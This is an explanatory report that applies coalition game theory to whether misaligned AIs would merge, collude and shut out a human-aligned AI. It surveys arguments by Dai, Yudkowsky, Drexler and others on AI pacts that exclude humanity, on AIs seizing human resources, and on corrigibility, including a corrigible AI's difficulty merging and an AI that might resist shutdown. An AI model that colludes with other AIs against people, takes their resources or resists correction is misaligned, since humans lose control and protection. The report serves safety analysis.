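# Whether misaligned AI systems would merge with each other and exclude human-aligned AIs

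## The question, and the game theory it needs

In a hypothetical merger of AI systems, two or more AIs hand their resources to one joint agent, which pursues an agreed compromise of their goals. Writers on AI safety discuss mergers because the world may come to contain several AIs powerful enough to compete for control of it. Some may be misaligned, with goals that their makers did not intend and humans do not share. Others may be human-aligned, acting in the interests of humans or of some group of them. Misaligned AIs may not all want the same things, so it is unclear whether they would merge. It is also unclear whether a merger would include a human-aligned AI.

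No merger of this kind has happened. Work on the question consists of arguments, mathematical models, imagined scenarios and experiments on weaker systems. Much of it draws, openly or not, on the game theory of coalitions.

### Three parties

The smallest case that raises the question has two misaligned AIs, M1 and M2, and one human-aligned AI, H. All three may come to an agreement. M1 and M2 may merge without H. H may join one of them against the other. Or all three may stay separate and keep competing or fighting.

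M1 and M2 have a reason to deal with each other, even though neither cares about the other's goal, because fighting destroys resources both could use. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives the arithmetic for two states that dispute a territory, and the same arithmetic applies here. Let the disputed resources be worth 1, let M1 win a fight with probability p, and let the fight destroy a fraction d of the value. By fighting, M1 can expect p(1 − d) and M2 can expect (1 − p)(1 − d), which add up to 1 − d. A peaceful division destroys nothing, so it can give each side what it would expect from a fight and still have d left to share. For example, if each side is equally likely to win and the fight would destroy a fifth of the value, each expects 0.4 from fighting, and a deal leaves another 0.2 to share.

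James Fearon argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that settlements which both sides prefer to a destructive fight exist under very broad conditions, so a failure to reach one needs explaining. One explanation is private information. Each side knows its own strength better than the other does and has reason to exaggerate it. Another explanation, which Powell considers central, is that the parties cannot commit to keeping a settlement. If power is shifting fast towards M1, M1 cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, so M2 may prefer to fight now. Part of the appeal of a merger is that it would remove this problem, because there would no longer be a separate M1 that could break its promise.

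The same arithmetic holds between M1 and H, and between M2 and H. The losses from fighting give all three a reason to settle with one another, but do not by themselves give M1 and M2 a reason to leave H out. Whether they have such a reason depends on what each group could achieve without the rest.

### What a coalition can block

A coalition is any set of parties that act together, and the grand coalition contains every party. The value of a coalition S, written v(S), is what S can secure for its members whatever outsiders do. In the simplest version of the theory, members can divide that value however they like. This is a significant simplification for AIs with different goals, because they can transfer resources to each other but not the satisfaction of their goals.

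Suppose somebody proposes a division of what the grand coalition can get. *The Core* (Narahari, 2012), a set of lecture notes on cooperative games, gives the standard test. If a coalition's own value is larger than the sum of its members' proposed shares, it is a blocking coalition, because its members could leave, divide what they can secure by themselves, and all be better off. The core is the set of divisions that no coalition can block, meaning that the shares add up to the value of the grand coalition and every smaller coalition receives at least its own value.

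Suppose M1, M2 and H can each secure 0 alone and 1 if all three cooperate. Let a be the value that M1 and M2 can secure together, b the value for M1 and H, and c the value for M2 and H. *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core* (Dehez and Pacini, 2024) uses this game and shows that any three-party game in which cooperation produces a gain can be put in this form by subtracting what each party has alone and dividing by the total gain. The 0 therefore stands for whatever a party could secure alone, which may be substantial. For example, suppose M1 and M2 could each hold 30 units of resources alone, H could hold 20, and all three could have 100 if they wasted nothing on conflict. Full agreement then gains them 20 units, which become the 1 in the rescaled game. A share of 0.1 gives H 2 of those units, for a total of 22.

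When any two parties can take everything, a = b = c = 1. If the three parties split the 1 equally, M1 and M2 can leave and take a half each. H, now with nothing, can offer M1 0.6 and keep 0.4. M2, now with nothing, can offer H a half, and so on without end. Whenever one party has a positive share, the other two together have less than the 1 they could get without it. Every division therefore has a blocking coalition, so the core is empty. Narahari calls this the three-person majority game and uses 300 dollars as the total to be divided.

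The general condition takes three lines. M1 and M2 will block unless they receive at least a between them, and since there is only 1 to divide, H can have at most 1 − a. By the same reasoning M2 can have at most 1 − b, and M1 at most 1 − c. The three ceilings add up to 3 − (a + b + c), and the shares have to add up to 1, so a stable division exists exactly when a + b + c is at most 2. (No pair may be worth more than 1, or somebody's ceiling would fall below the 0 that it can secure alone.)

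H's ceiling is its marginal contribution to the grand coalition, which is the amount it adds to the coalition's value by joining. H raises that value from a to 1, so its ceiling is 1 − a. What H could do with M1 alone or with M2 alone affects its floor but not its ceiling. Because M1 and M2 have ceilings too, H must get at least b + c − 1 whenever that number is positive.

If a = 0.9 and b = c = 0.5, the sum is 1.9, so the core is not empty and H can get at most 0.1. Giving 0.45 to M1, 0.45 to M2 and 0.1 to H is stable, and so is giving them 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If a falls to 0.6 while b and c stay the same, the sum is 1.6 and H can get up to 0.4. A division of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 is then stable, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 still is. H's maximum rises because M1 and M2 can get less without H, not because H is stronger or a better partner to either AI.

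The core sets a range for each party's share, and bargaining determines the point within it. One well-known rule for choosing a point is the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of its marginal contributions over all the orders in which the coalition could assemble. H's Shapley value is (b + c)/6 + (1 − a)/3. With b = c = 0.5 and a = 0.9, H would get 0.2, twice its ceiling in the core. M1 and M2 would share the remaining 0.8, so they would leave to get 0.9 on their own. With a = 0.6, H would get 0.3, and M1 and M2 would have no reason to leave. Dehez and Pacini prove that only the most valuable pair needs checking. The Shapley value is stable exactly when that pair's value is no more than 1 minus a quarter of the sum of the other two pairs' values. With the same b and c, it is therefore unstable when M1 and M2 can produce more than 0.75 without H.

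| a (M1 with M2) | b and c (H with either) | a + b + c | Core | H's share in the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | empty | none |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.3 | empty | none |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.9 | not empty | 0 to 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 | not empty | 0 to 0.4 |

If the core is empty, then for any division among the three, some group could do better by breaking away. Predicting what happens instead requires a model of the bargaining. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria and the Core in Three-Player Games* (Moldovanu, 1992) provides one. A player proposes a coalition and a division, the other members accept or reject in turn, and whoever rejects makes the next proposal. The game ends when a coalition forms, and anyone outside it gets zero. Moldovanu looks for outcomes that no group can upset with a deviation that is itself stable. If the value is freely divisible and the core is not empty, all three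 parties join, apart from ties. If the core is empty, one pair forms and the third party gets nothing.

When a pair forms, its members divide the payoff so that nobody gains by changing partners. If H is in the pair, it gets (b + c − a)/2. In the table's second row, H would get 0.25 in a pair and 0 if left out, and which pair forms can depend on who makes the first proposal. In the third row, H is a worse partner to each AI, but it has a place in the grand coalition, with a share of at most 0.1. So if H becomes more useful to M1 and to M2 separately, it can lose a small but secure share and face a risk of getting nothing in return for a chance of getting more. In this model, H can be completely excluded only if the core is empty or if a = 1, in which case H adds nothing to what M1 and M2 can get without it.

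All this assumes that the grand coalition is worth at least as much as any pair, which may not be true if H is hard to combine with. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) subtracts from each coalition's value a coordination penalty that grows more than proportionally with its size. In the paper's worked example, two language-model agents together are worth 0.21, and adding a third with useful skills of its own lowers the value to 0.07. A party in that position has a negative marginal contribution, so the other two would do better to leave it out even if it asked for no share.

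### Agreements that bind

When we use the core, we assume that the members of a coalition can make binding commitments, which are agreements that no member can later break, even if it would gain by doing so. Courts can enforce such agreements between companies, but AIs that are stronger than any court would need some other means of enforcement.

One candidate is inspecting source code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that read each other before they act. Its main case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Ordinary players defect. But two programs that each cooperate only with an exact copy of themselves will cooperate when they meet, and neither owner can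 gain by submitting a different program, because any change sets off defection. A less brittle program searches for a proof, up to some fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Earlier work had shown that two copies of this program cooperate when the permitted length is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues put the theory into a form a computer can check, then relaxed the assumption that each program sees all of the other. In their experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation.

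These are short programs playing a game with two moves. They show that a verifiable conditional promise between machines is possible in principle and needs no outside enforcer. They don't show whether one large neural network could prove something similar about another. The same paper points out that other agents may be able to query a deployed model without ever seeing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

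Commitment can help or hurt H. A division outside the core may survive for two reasons, according to Narahari's summary of the economist Roger Myerson. The members of a coalition may have bound themselves not to leave without the others' consent. If binding agreements are impossible, members may still turn down a better offer for fear that the next round of bargaining will leave them worse off than before. Suppose that a = 0.9 and that H holds a share of 0.2, above its ceiling. M1 and M2 would gain by leaving, but a binding agreement, perhaps made when H was relatively stronger, would stop them. Without one, M1 has to consider what M2 would do to it once H was gone. The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin built a model of coalitions around that worry.

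### Three ways for H to lose

Three bad outcomes for H get almost the same score in the rescaled game. M1 and M2 may merge without H and keep the gains, which leaves H with the 20 units it had in the 100-unit example. They may admit H but give it almost none of the gains, so that it has a little over 20. Or they may attack H and take what it had, which might leave it with nothing. For the humans whose interests H serves, the first two outcomes differ little, but the third may be far worse.

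These cases differ in the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Mohseni (2026) distinguishes this from what each party would have had if the others had never existed. The paper, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a bargain between humans and AI with no separate human-aligned AI. Bargaining guarantees a party only its disagreement point. If the stronger side can harm the weaker one, the weaker side's disagreement point can be well below what it had before the two met. The weaker side may then accept a peaceful and efficient agreement that leaves it worse off than if they had never met.

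A merger could lower H's disagreement point without any conflict with H. Economists call a coalition's effect on those outside it an externality. Suppose H can hold its 20 units while M1 and M2 are guarding against each other, but only 5 against the two combined. With a = 0.9, M1 and M2 together can get 78 units on their own, so the most H can get in an agreement is 100 − 78 = 22. If the merged agent can also take 15 units from H without loss, the pair can get 93, and the most H can get falls to 7. H would then be better off accepting an offer of 6 than refusing and keeping 5, even though it would have lost most of its original 20 units.

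The simple model cannot represent this change, because it has only one number for what H can secure alone. That number can be 20, which ignores the merger, or 5, which treats the merger as certain. The usual convention is to take the worst case, which is why the definition of coalition value includes the words "whatever outsiders do". *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), a study of compromise between distant agents that cannot communicate, shows why the choice matters. In one example, three players who each pursue their own goals receive 5, 5 and 15. The first two can switch to a shared goal and get 8 each. The third player had been benefiting from their separate projects, so its payoff falls from 15 to 5, though nobody has threatened it or taken anything from it. If the third player is credited with 15 on its own and the other two with 8 each as a pair, no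 feasible division satisfies everyone, so the core is empty.

Guo and colleagues exclude such effects by assuming that an agent's result depends on its own team and not on how the other agents have organised themselves. That assumption is reasonable for agents that divide up office work, but it poorly fits AIs that compete for the same land, energy and computing power. Any conclusion the model gives about H's safety outside a merger may therefore not hold for such AIs.

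### Leaving out humans, and leaving out their AI

Much of the writing on this subject argues that AIs would exclude humans. Some of the reasons given for that do not apply to the claim that AIs would exclude H.

*AGI Ruin*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), holds that humans cannot take part in coordination schemes between superintelligences because they cannot reason reliably about the systems' code. Yudkowsky expects that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other but not with humanity. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion based on how quickly and richly the parties can communicate. It argues that powerful parties who can exchange offers quickly will reach an agreement before a slower party can contribute.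 The post compares humans to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers against each other, when those powers understand each other far better than the tribe understands either.

If H is about as capable as M1 and M2, then unlike the tribe, it can read code, offer proofs about its own behaviour and bargain at their speed. *AGI Ruin* doesn't mention such a party at this point, and the LessWrong post assumes that none exists, since its scenario begins with humans who have failed to solve alignment and are trying to manage without it.

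The post also argues that the AIs would gain nothing by adding signatories, because they would have to divide the cosmos among more of them. This might seem to apply to H as well. In the three-party game, the argument is right if a = 1, because M1 and M2 already have everything and any share for H comes out of theirs. If a = 0.9, H adds 0.1, so M1 and M2 can admit it, give it 0.05 and both come out ahead. The argument therefore holds only if the newcomer has nothing to add. That may well be true of humans facing superintelligences, but for H it depends on what H controls.

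Wei Dai, another writer on LessWrong, is one of the few to argue that the human-aligned AI itself might be unable to join. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai suggests that a corrigible AI, which lets humans correct it, change it or shut it down, seemingly could not merge with an AI that gives humans no such power. In the notation used here, this is a claim about b, c and the value of the grand coalition. H may have plenty of resources and still add little, because the other AIs cannot merge with it.

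A commenter on the LessWrong post objects that wholly misaligned AIs are an unlikely starting point. The commenter argues that AIs partly aligned with humanity would naturally rally around that alignment and form the first coalition, and that the misaligned AIs would band together in response. There would then be several parties like H, and M1 and M2, rather than H, would have to worry about their marginal contribution.

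## Wei Dai's merger argument: can a corrigible AI join?

Wei Dai's doubt about corrigible AIs rests on an account of merging that Dai gave eleven years earlier in a mailing list message, *trade or merge?* (Dai 2008). Dai compares two AIs that want to cooperate with two corporations that want to do the same. Corporations that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on agency costs, which are the losses that arise when managers pursue their own interests instead of the owners'.

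Two AIs could merge by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then handing it all their information and physical assets. (A utility function assigns each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers.) The new AI would have no separate interests, so there would be no continuing agency costs. The parents would have to check its design only once, while building it. Dai thinks this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, which the source-code agreements studied by Duclaux and colleagues require. Dai does not discuss how each AI would know that the other had handed over everything it owned.

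Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals. Minds that could not merge could each modify themselves to maximise the same combined function, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that they had done so. That process might stop at two groups, because no third party would be left. In the 2008 message, Dai gives no reason for the AIs to exclude anyone. M1, M2 and H would all merge, and what H's humans got would depend on H's weight in the average.

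### Why a weighted sum, and which weights

The economist John Harsanyi gave a reason for compromises to take this form. He proved that if a joint agent maximises expected utility and always prefers one option to another when every party does, its utility function must be a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions. Treutlein adds that agents who carry out a compromise separately must all use the same weights, or they will miss outcomes that they would all prefer.

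Suppose M1 wants paperclips and M2 wants thumbtacks. One site can yield 100 paperclips or 40 thumbtacks, and another can yield 40 paperclips or 100 thumbtacks. If the AIs split each site in half, each AI gets 70 of its product. A joint agent that counts a paperclip and a thumbtack equally would use each site for the product it yields more of and make 100 of each. But if the AI running the first site counted a thumbtack as worth three paperclips, and the AI running the second counted a paperclip as worth three thumbtacks, they would make only 40 of each.

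Harsanyi's theorem does not fix the weights. Utility functions have no common unit, so multiplying all of M1's numbers by ten has the same effect as making its weight ten times larger. The parties have to agree on a scale and then bargain. *Value handshakes*, a LessWrong page on such mergers, illustrates one possible rule with an example by the blogger Scott Alexander. Two AIs agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war and the other 40%, so they build a successor that turns the universe into paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. Under this rule, H's weight would depend on how well it could fight, regardless of how many people it served.

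Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would not always produce that mix. If every resource makes paperclips and thumbtacks equally well, each paperclip adds 0.6 to the sum and each thumbtack adds 0.4, so the joint agent makes only paperclips. The parties can instead draw lots, with a 60% chance of a successor that makes only paperclips and a 40% chance of one that makes only thumbtacks. Humans might dislike this lottery, since many would rather keep a small part of the world for certain than take a 40% chance of all of it. But if humans value extra resources less the more they have, a weighted sum can give them a definite portion, because their first few units add more to the sum than they would if M1 had them.

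Harsanyi's result also assumes that the parties agree about how likely each outcome is. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which they disagree. Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan before they see the cake. No robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities would carry it out.

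An efficient joint agent has to shift its weights as it learns, towards the party whose beliefs better fit what it observes. Alice gave red a probability nine times as high as Bob did. If they start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. Dai's 2008 formula instead averages the parties' beliefs and their utilities separately, so an agent using it with equal weights would have split the cake and left each of them with 20. Because the weights shift in an efficient merger, joining one is partly a bet by H on its own forecasts. If M1 predicts the world better than H does, the joint agent will serve H's humans less and less, under terms that H accepted.

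### How corrigibility gets in the way

One of two conclusions Dai drew in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* is that if AIs can merge easily, preserving today's legal institutions would probably not protect humans left outside the mergers. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people could live comfortably among far more capable robots, much as retirees live in a foreign country, if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected humans. Dai replied that AIs which can merge would have no reason to use laws among themselves.

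The other conclusion is that a safety method meant to keep an AI competitive must preserve its ability to coordinate, since that ability is probably an important part of what makes an AI competitive. Corrigibility may not preserve it, because a corrigible AI seemingly cannot merge with one that is not corrigible in the same way.

A corrigible AI would have trouble joining because humans must be able to correct its successors too. MIRI researchers defined a corrigible AI as one that, among other things, preserves its programmers' ability to correct it even as it builds new systems. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes the same condition and proves that, for one set of values, the chance of breaking it stays bounded even when an agent creates others. A joint agent built by M1 and H would be a successor of H. If it obeyed H's humans, they could stop it from pursuing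 M1's goals, so M1 would have given up its resources for a share that lasted only as long as they allowed. If it did not obey them, H would have broken the condition by building it.

Two human-aligned AIs might face this obstacle with each other, although M1 and M2 do not. If one answered to a government and the other to that government's rival, each would have to build a successor that its own overseers could shut down. This weakens the LessWrong commenter's suggestion that partly aligned AIs would be the first to band together.

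In a 2019 sequel, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai pointed out that copies of one AI that all answer to the same person can coordinate without merging their utility functions. A company whose workers were all AIs aligned to its chief executive would avoid almost all the costs that conflicting aims create in human organisations. Some countries might put all their productive resources under one such AI. H could therefore be very large but still unable to merge with M1 or M2.

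H could still trade with M1 and M2, which could merge with each other and then sign a treaty with H as a separate party. By being corrigible, H would lose only what a merger saves over a treaty. In the three-party game, using a treaty instead of a full merger lowers the value of the grand coalition. If that value falls from 1 to 0.94 while M1 and M2 can still get 0.9 without H, the most H can get falls from 0.1 to 0.04.

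### The price of including H

Dai gives no numbers, but an invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose H offers M1 a share s for merging, M1 could get d elsewhere, and there is a probability p that humans will undo the deal and leave M1 with nothing. M1 accepts only if s(1 − p) is at least d, so the lowest share it will take is d/(1 − p). With d = 0.4 and no risk, M1 would accept 0.40. With p = 0.3, it would need 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, leaving H with 0.43 instead of 0.60. If p is above 0.6, no share is large enough.

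In a three-way merger, both misaligned AIs would want compensation for the risk. If they can get 0.9 as a pair, they would be willing to include H only if they got at least 0.9/(1 − p) between them, where p is the probability of that risk. A 5% risk cuts the most that H can keep from 0.1 to about 0.05, and a 10% risk cuts it to zero.

These figures assume that M1 cannot take its resources back after joining. If it could, and could still get d elsewhere, it would lose nothing by trying, and it would accept 0.40 whatever the value of p. M1 hands everything to the joint agent in a merger, but it risks only the latest step in a treaty that the parties carry out in small steps. A corrigible AI should therefore find it easier to trade than to merge.

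### Could humans authorise the deal?

H might negotiate the terms of a merger, then ask its humans to approve them and give up their power to shut down the joint agent. In one of the AI Futures Project's scenarios, an aligned AI refers a deal to its government. Under a strict definition of corrigibility, approval would not be enough, because every successor must still respect shutdown commands. But a corrigible AI also lets humans change it, so they could remove that condition first. Dai's "seemingly" is therefore apt, because humans may be able to free H to merge even though it cannot do so on its own initiative.

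The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses a looser notion of corrigibility in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) and the comments below it. He describes an AI that does what its users would want on reflection, which would usually include keeping them in control, but might not. Dai objected that such an AI could resist being switched off if it judged that its users would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Because the AI acts on its judgment of what users would want, it could help humans into a binding merger, but it also protects them less if that judgment is wrong. Christiano accepted that there might be a case for enforcing corrigibility anyway.

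The humans' waiver would also have to be credible. M1 would have little reason to trust a signed promise while a working off switch existed, so the humans would have to make shutdown impossible. They could then not correct any flaw in the joint agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns more generally that AI systems could help people make credible commitments, but that those commitments could also prevent recourse when the stakes are high. If Yudkowsky is right that humans cannot reason reliably about such systems' code, they would also have to rely on H's judgement that the joint agent was sound. They may also value the power to correct an AI for its own sake. In Mohseni's model, humans who value this power in itself stay above their baseline only if the AI cares enough to accept correction.

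Dai made a related point to Christiano using chess. Someone playing against a superhuman AI may know that it is getting into better positions, but their only recourse is to hand every decision to another AI that plays directly to win. Humans who authorised a merger would be making a similar choice, removing H's handicap by giving up the control that corrigibility was meant to preserve.

Christiano thought the coordination problem was probably manageable. *The strategy-stealing assumption* is about whether humans with aligned AI could match any strategy open to an unaligned AI. Crediting Dai, Christiano listed easier coordination among AIs with explicit values as one way this could fail. Parties that are not ready to fix their values could still draw lots for control, divide what a joint venture produces and decide later how to use it, or vote to overrule certain uses. None of these methods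 requires merging utility functions, so a corrigible AI might be able to use them. However, Christiano expected many of them to work much better among humans with similar preferences or a reasonable level of trust. The post also starts from a world in which humans control 99% of resources. In dealing with M1 and M2, H would have neither that common ground nor that share of resources.

### AIs without utility functions

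Dai's account is simplest for AIs with explicit utility functions, which today's neural networks do not have. Sceptics on LessWrong have said that expecting neural networks to merge their utility functions makes little more sense than expecting humans to. They have also compared an AI reading another AI's code to a person looking at someone else's brain scan.

Dai replied that self-improving AIs will probably end up with some explicit representation of their values, since this would make them less vulnerable to drift and manipulation. Even without one, two AIs could negotiate over a successor's values and build it together. Dai sees having and raising children as the closest human equivalent, though AIs could probably do it more efficiently and effectively. The AIs might also isolate the parts of their networks that encode their preferences, then optimise for a weighted average of those parts'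 outputs. AIs that could not do this would be at a disadvantage against those that could.

These are conjectures about future systems. Engineers already combine models by averaging their weights, but that does not show that the result pursues a compromise between two agents' goals. If Dai's conjectures are right, H may be at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to off switches. Dai expects AIs with simple values, such as a paperclip maximiser, to find it easier to make those values explicit and to build a joint successor. Human values are complicated, and people are still working out what they are.

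### If coordination improves gradually

Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, accepts that some AIs will eventually coordinate with each other much better than humans can, but he expects this ability to develop gradually. Humans would then see power concentrating and could pull back before the harm became extreme. By the time humans handed over control, AIs would coordinate only modestly better than people do. Smarter successors would deal with a flawless coalition of AIs. Barnett also argues that even the very powerful routinely lose less by working within a system of law than by going to war.

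Current systems are far from coordinating flawlessly. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports tests in which language-model agents able to negotiate contracts performed poorly in asymmetric settings.

Dai asked Barnett how anyone could know that a solution would still exist after humans had handed over control, and suggested that the only solution might be for humans to stay in charge until they find a safer path. Barnett answered that if a problem is neither imminent nor clearly inevitable, smarter agents with more information can probably solve it better. Dai replied that it matters how those agents come about, and preferred to increase the intelligence of biological humans while holding off on AI.

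If Barnett is right about the pace, H has more time before mergers become reliable. Until then, a corrigible AI loses little by being unable to merge, and H could use the time to make treaties with M1 and M2. Those treaties would still have to hold once reliable mergers were possible, and H would face the commitment problem that Powell describes.

Dai returned to these concerns in November 2025 in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of AI risks that Dai had tried to make easier to understand. The list includes corrigibility among the alignment ideas that have problems, and has another entry on the risk that high coordination ability will concentrate resources and power. It has no separate entry on a corrigible AI's inability to merge. In the comments, a reader proposed spreading power over AI more widely, and Dai answered that this would make almost all the listed problems worse.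 Dai's first choice is still to pause or stop AI development.

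## Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences, and the replies

Dai's argument concerns which AIs could merge. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points on MIRI's website, Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a broader claim that does not depend on merging. Point 34 is his prediction that twenty superintelligences would leave humanity out. He regards this as an equilibrium, a state that none of the twenty would have reason to leave. In point 35, he adds that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent, even if people think they are playing its members off against each other.

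Robin Hanson has called it quite implausible that all advanced AIs would naturally merge into one system and so remove the checks that competition provides. In *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk*, a commenter answers Hanson by quoting point 34. That point requires less than a merger, since twenty AIs could keep their own goals and resources and still honour a pact, as allied states do.

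The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's later book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains a fuller version of the claim. One of its pages, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, begins with the reservation that it is hard to say whether several AIs of comparable ability will ever exist, because one AI might gain an early lead and control the whole world. The question of which AIs would join together arises only if that does not happen.

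### What the claim assumes

Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences would not need similar goals to cooperate. In a 2022 online discussion, he said they would gain from cooperating unless their goals were exact opposites or related in some equally unusual way. They would need to know what to expect of each other, and he sketched how this might work. Each AI would consider the range of minds that another might have, estimate how far those minds would cooperate, and cooperate if the estimate passed some threshold. It could do this without a complete copy of the other's code.

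The LessWrong post that compares humans to a tribe between two colonial powers gives one reason to think superintelligences could make such predictions. Choosing well largely means predicting which action will best serve a goal. Since all reasoners have the same world to predict, better ones should converge on similar methods, and each could then learn a lot about the others by examining its own reasoning. The post compares the superintelligences to two suspects whom the police question separately. If the two know each other well, each can guess which alibi the other will give. A third suspect, whom they hardly know, gives an alibi that doesn't match, although the other two never meant to harm him.

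This argument is weaker on trust than on prediction. Two AIs may reason equally well about physics and still differ in whether they keep promises. The post answers that a method of reasoning that led to secret betrayal would leave everyone worse off if everyone used it, so good reasoners would give it up. But that follows only if the AIs are so alike that one cannot betray the pact without the others doing the same. An AI that thinks it differs slightly from the rest could still expect to gain by cheating. The supplement therefore also relies on the possibility that AIs might inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy, or build a joint successor of the kind Dai describes.

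Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans could do none of this. If an AI invited humans to help oversee the design of a new AI that both sides could trust, the humans could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. Yudkowsky added in the 2022 discussion that if humans could judge AIs well enough to join their pact, they would not need to set several AIs against each other. They could instead bargain with one AI, or build one they knew would cooperate.

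The claim also assumes that the AIs gain nothing by giving humans a share. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an AI that robbed humans need not look like a thief to other AIs, just as nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking eggs from a hen. AIs could consistently respect each other's property while ignoring human property. The supplement also imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and control of every big decision. Nobody could predict when the human residents would take over, but few people would expect the arrangement to last.

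Inability to verify an AI's code and lack of leverage over it are separate obstacles to a deal. A person who could read the code perfectly would still get nothing from the twenty superintelligences if the AIs could take whatever that person owned without losing anything themselves. A person who controlled something the AIs needed might get a deal without understanding their code at all, if there were another way to hold them to it.

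### Excluding the slower negotiator

According to the LessWrong post, parties who negotiate faster will shut out a slower one. This argument doesn't require the faster parties to read each other's code or reason similarly. The post's examples include oligarchs who hate each other but still exploit a population together.

In the post's main story, two industrial nations arrive in the territory of a pre-industrial tribe. They hate each other far more than they hate the tribe, and a clever member of the tribe tries to use this. He offers each nation his knowledge of the land, passes some of what he hears from one to the other, and finally proposes to help one nation trap its rival in return for protection and a share of the proceeds. The nation takes the offer seriously. But before it next meets the tribe, it meets its rival many times to argue over territory and trade. It seeks a minor advantage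 by hinting at the tribe's hostility. This makes the rival suspect a trap, so the tribe's offer loses value. Once both nations understand the scheme, the rival makes a counter-offer the tribe can't match.

How often the parties meet could by itself decide which partner a nation chooses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a deal between the tribe and one nation could produce gains of 40, while a deal between the two nations could produce only 30. At each meeting, the parties find half of the remaining gains. After one meeting with the tribe, the nation has found gains of 20. After four meetings with its rival, it has found about 28, so it chooses the rival, even though a deal with the tribe could produce more. If the nation had also met the tribe four times, it would have found gains of 37.5 and chosen the tribe.

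Negotiating speed therefore matters most when the faster parties can commit to not reopening a deal. Otherwise, the tribe could keep negotiating and eventually make a better offer.

A critic replied that colonial history looks little like this story. Colonial powers raced and fought each other, and various peoples allied with one side or another. In North America the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, and the critic thought their choice of allies had probably mattered. The post's author asked how often the colonised had ended up better off for such efforts, especially when they tried to play both sides. The critic had claimed only that outcomes varied greatly. The history gives little support to the idea that the strong always unite, but it also gives little reason to expect that the weak will do well when the strong are divided.

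### Drexler's conditions for collusion

Eric Drexler, who wrote an influential book on nanotechnology, disputes the inference that AIs would unite because they are superintelligent. He argued in 2022 that many researchers treat collusion among advanced AIs as inevitable without having shown that it is. For systems that answer questions, he proposes that developers use several different systems to suggest answers and others to criticise them, and arrange the systems' work so that no shared deception could succeed. The table lists Drexler's conditions, and its last column adds what one might expect of M1, M2 and H if they competed openly for resources.

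| | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | M1, M2 and H in open competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | few | many | few |
| Effect of a defector | the plan survives | the plan fails | depends on the defector's power |
| Similarity | shared histories and goals | different histories, adversarial goals | different goals, perhaps similar training |
| Communication | free | limited | free |
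| Decisions | repeated, with visible actions | single, hard to observe | repeated, partly visible |
| Knowledge of these circumstances | common to all | not shared | mostly common |

Most entries in the last column favour collusion. Drexler's hindrances come from how developers build and run a system, and independent AIs with their own resources would have no developer to impose them. His argument is therefore strongest before the situation in this report's three-party example arises.

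The second row may matter more than the first. Suppose each of twenty AIs has an independent 95% chance of keeping a pact. If a single defector can ruin the pact, it succeeds only 36% of the time. If it needs just eleven of the twenty, it almost always succeeds. One defector would ruin a pact to give a false answer that any one critic could expose, but an agreement to divide up territory could survive the loss of several members, especially weak ones.

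Another participant questioned whether larger numbers make collusion harder. Authoritarian rulers keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough supporters for a coup. Drexler answered that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among humans, and that developers could deliberately make AIs diverse. The participant agreed that there are examples on both sides. A third reader pointed out that copies of one model would have no reason to betray each other. Drexler agreed that such cases need care, and said that for some purposes developers must treat many copies as a single source of information.

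Drexler had argued only that some arrangements of AIs would not collude, so examples of arrangements that would collude did not refute him. He said critics would need something like a theorem to dismiss the whole approach. Yudkowsky replied that he did not expect a formal proof either way. He agreed that some possible set of twenty superintelligences contains a defector, and that in another possible set all twenty pursue what humans would want on reflection and cooperate with humanity. He thought the harder question was which of these sets developers could produce with current training methods.

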